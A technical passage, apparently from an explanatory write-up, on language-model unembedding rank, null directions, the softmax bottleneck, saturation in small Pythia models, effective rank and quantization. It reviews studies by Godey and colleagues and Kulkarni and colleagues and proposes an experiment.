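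Biases can make the exchange more valuable. Suppose the middle token in the one-coordinate model with rows 1, 0 and −1 has a bias of 0.5. If normalization fixes the state's length at 1, $h$ is either 1 or −1, and the middle token is never the most likely. With a second, null coordinate, $h$ can be anything between −1 and 1. The middle token is then the most likely whenever $h$ is between −0.5 and 0.5, and its probability can reach 45%. But if the model used the second coordinate to promote the middle token, with the row $(0,1)$ and no bias, that probability could reach 58%. Whether a direction is more useful for controlling the scale or for telling tokens apart depends on which predictions the model has to make.

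### Whether the cost shows in practice

Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024), in *Why do small language models underperform?*, measured how many directions an unembedding needs. They froze several pretrained models and trained new unembeddings of limited rank on their final states, using about 150 million tokens. Performance began to drop noticeably when the rank fell below about 1,000, regardless of model size.

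In a model with several thousand coordinates, a dozen null directions should therefore hardly matter. GPT-2 Small has the clearest null space, but its 768 coordinates already put it below the threshold, so each direction is relatively valuable. The loss from 12 directions should still be small if the curve is smooth, because the other 756 can adapt during training.

Godey and colleagues also estimated the rank of language from text. They counted which tokens follow each four-token context in three text collections, then measured how well a table of limited rank can approximate the resulting probabilities. A rank of one or two thousand halved the error, but the error became negligible only at ranks above 10,000 to 15,000. These figures overestimate the rank a model needs, because many four-token contexts occur only a few times and their estimated probabilities are partly noise.

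They then proved an upper bound on the loss caused by limited rank. The bound grows with the square root of the sum of the squared singular values that an ideal unembedding would lose, but they note that the relation is not particularly strong. In Pythia-1B, the loss rose clearly only once the lost singular values would have made up more than 0.6 of the matrix's norm, or about 36% of the sum of squares. The bound also measures size in a way that Xu found misleading for choosing which directions to delete.

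The same paper linked the bottleneck to saturation, in which small models get worse late in training. This happened in Pythia models of up to 410 million parameters. Pythia-160M's perplexity on a benchmark of predicting the last word of a passage rose from 24.6 at its best checkpoint to 32.9 at the end of training. The unembedding's singular values had been growing more even, but around the time performance dropped, a few large ones suddenly became dominant. Godey and colleagues concluded that small models have difficulty mapping their few dimensions to the high-rank distribution of language.

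Kulkarni and colleagues disputed that explanation. Their sequential counterpart to Pythia-14M did not get worse late in training. When they then trained it on fewer tokens with a smaller batch size, its effective rank fell substantially, but its loss still did not rise. A collapsed spectrum is therefore not enough to cause saturation.

Across Kulkarni and colleagues' 108 models, those with a higher effective rank, meaning a more even spectrum, tended to have a lower loss on held-out text. The Spearman correlation (a correlation of rankings, from −1 to 1) was −0.70. But larger models and longer training raise effective rank and lower the loss. When the researchers controlled for all the training settings, the correlation shrank to −0.13 and was no longer statistically significant. Adding effective rank to a prediction of the loss from model size, compute and number of tokens did not make it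 more accurate.

The controlled result doesn't show that rank is harmless. If batch size and weight decay affect the loss partly through the rank, controlling for them removes part of the rank's effect. With 18 variants per model size, there may also be too little variation left to detect a small effect. The experiment does show that a low effective rank is an unreliable sign of a bad model, since some models with 28 million parameters had almost the same loss although their effective ranks ranged from 40% to 80% of the maximum.

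Low effective rank mattered more after quantization, which rounds a model's weights to save memory. Effective rank's correlation with the loss after rounding was −0.21 on ordinary text and −0.22 on code, even with all training settings controlled. Despite very low effective ranks, the smallest models trained with low weight decay did well before rounding, but they did much worse after it.

Rounding could also harm a model with an exact null space. It adds a small error to every entry of the unembedding, so a direction that the original matrix maps to zero would have a small random effect on the logits. If the model writes long vectors in that direction, this effect would add noise to its predictions. Kulkarni and colleagues did not test this, but one could compare the loss of GPT-2 Small after rounding its unembedding with and without the near-zero directions.

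Effective rank is too coarse to measure how a null space as small as GPT-2 Small's affects the loss. A more direct experiment would give a model of that size a separate learned scale, computed from the context and applied to the logits after the unembedding. If the near-zero directions exist to provide a scale, this model should have fewer of them and could use the freed directions to distinguish tokens. Comparing its loss with that of an otherwise identical model would measure the null space's effect. If the near-zero directions remained, dropout or another side effect of training would be the more likely cause.
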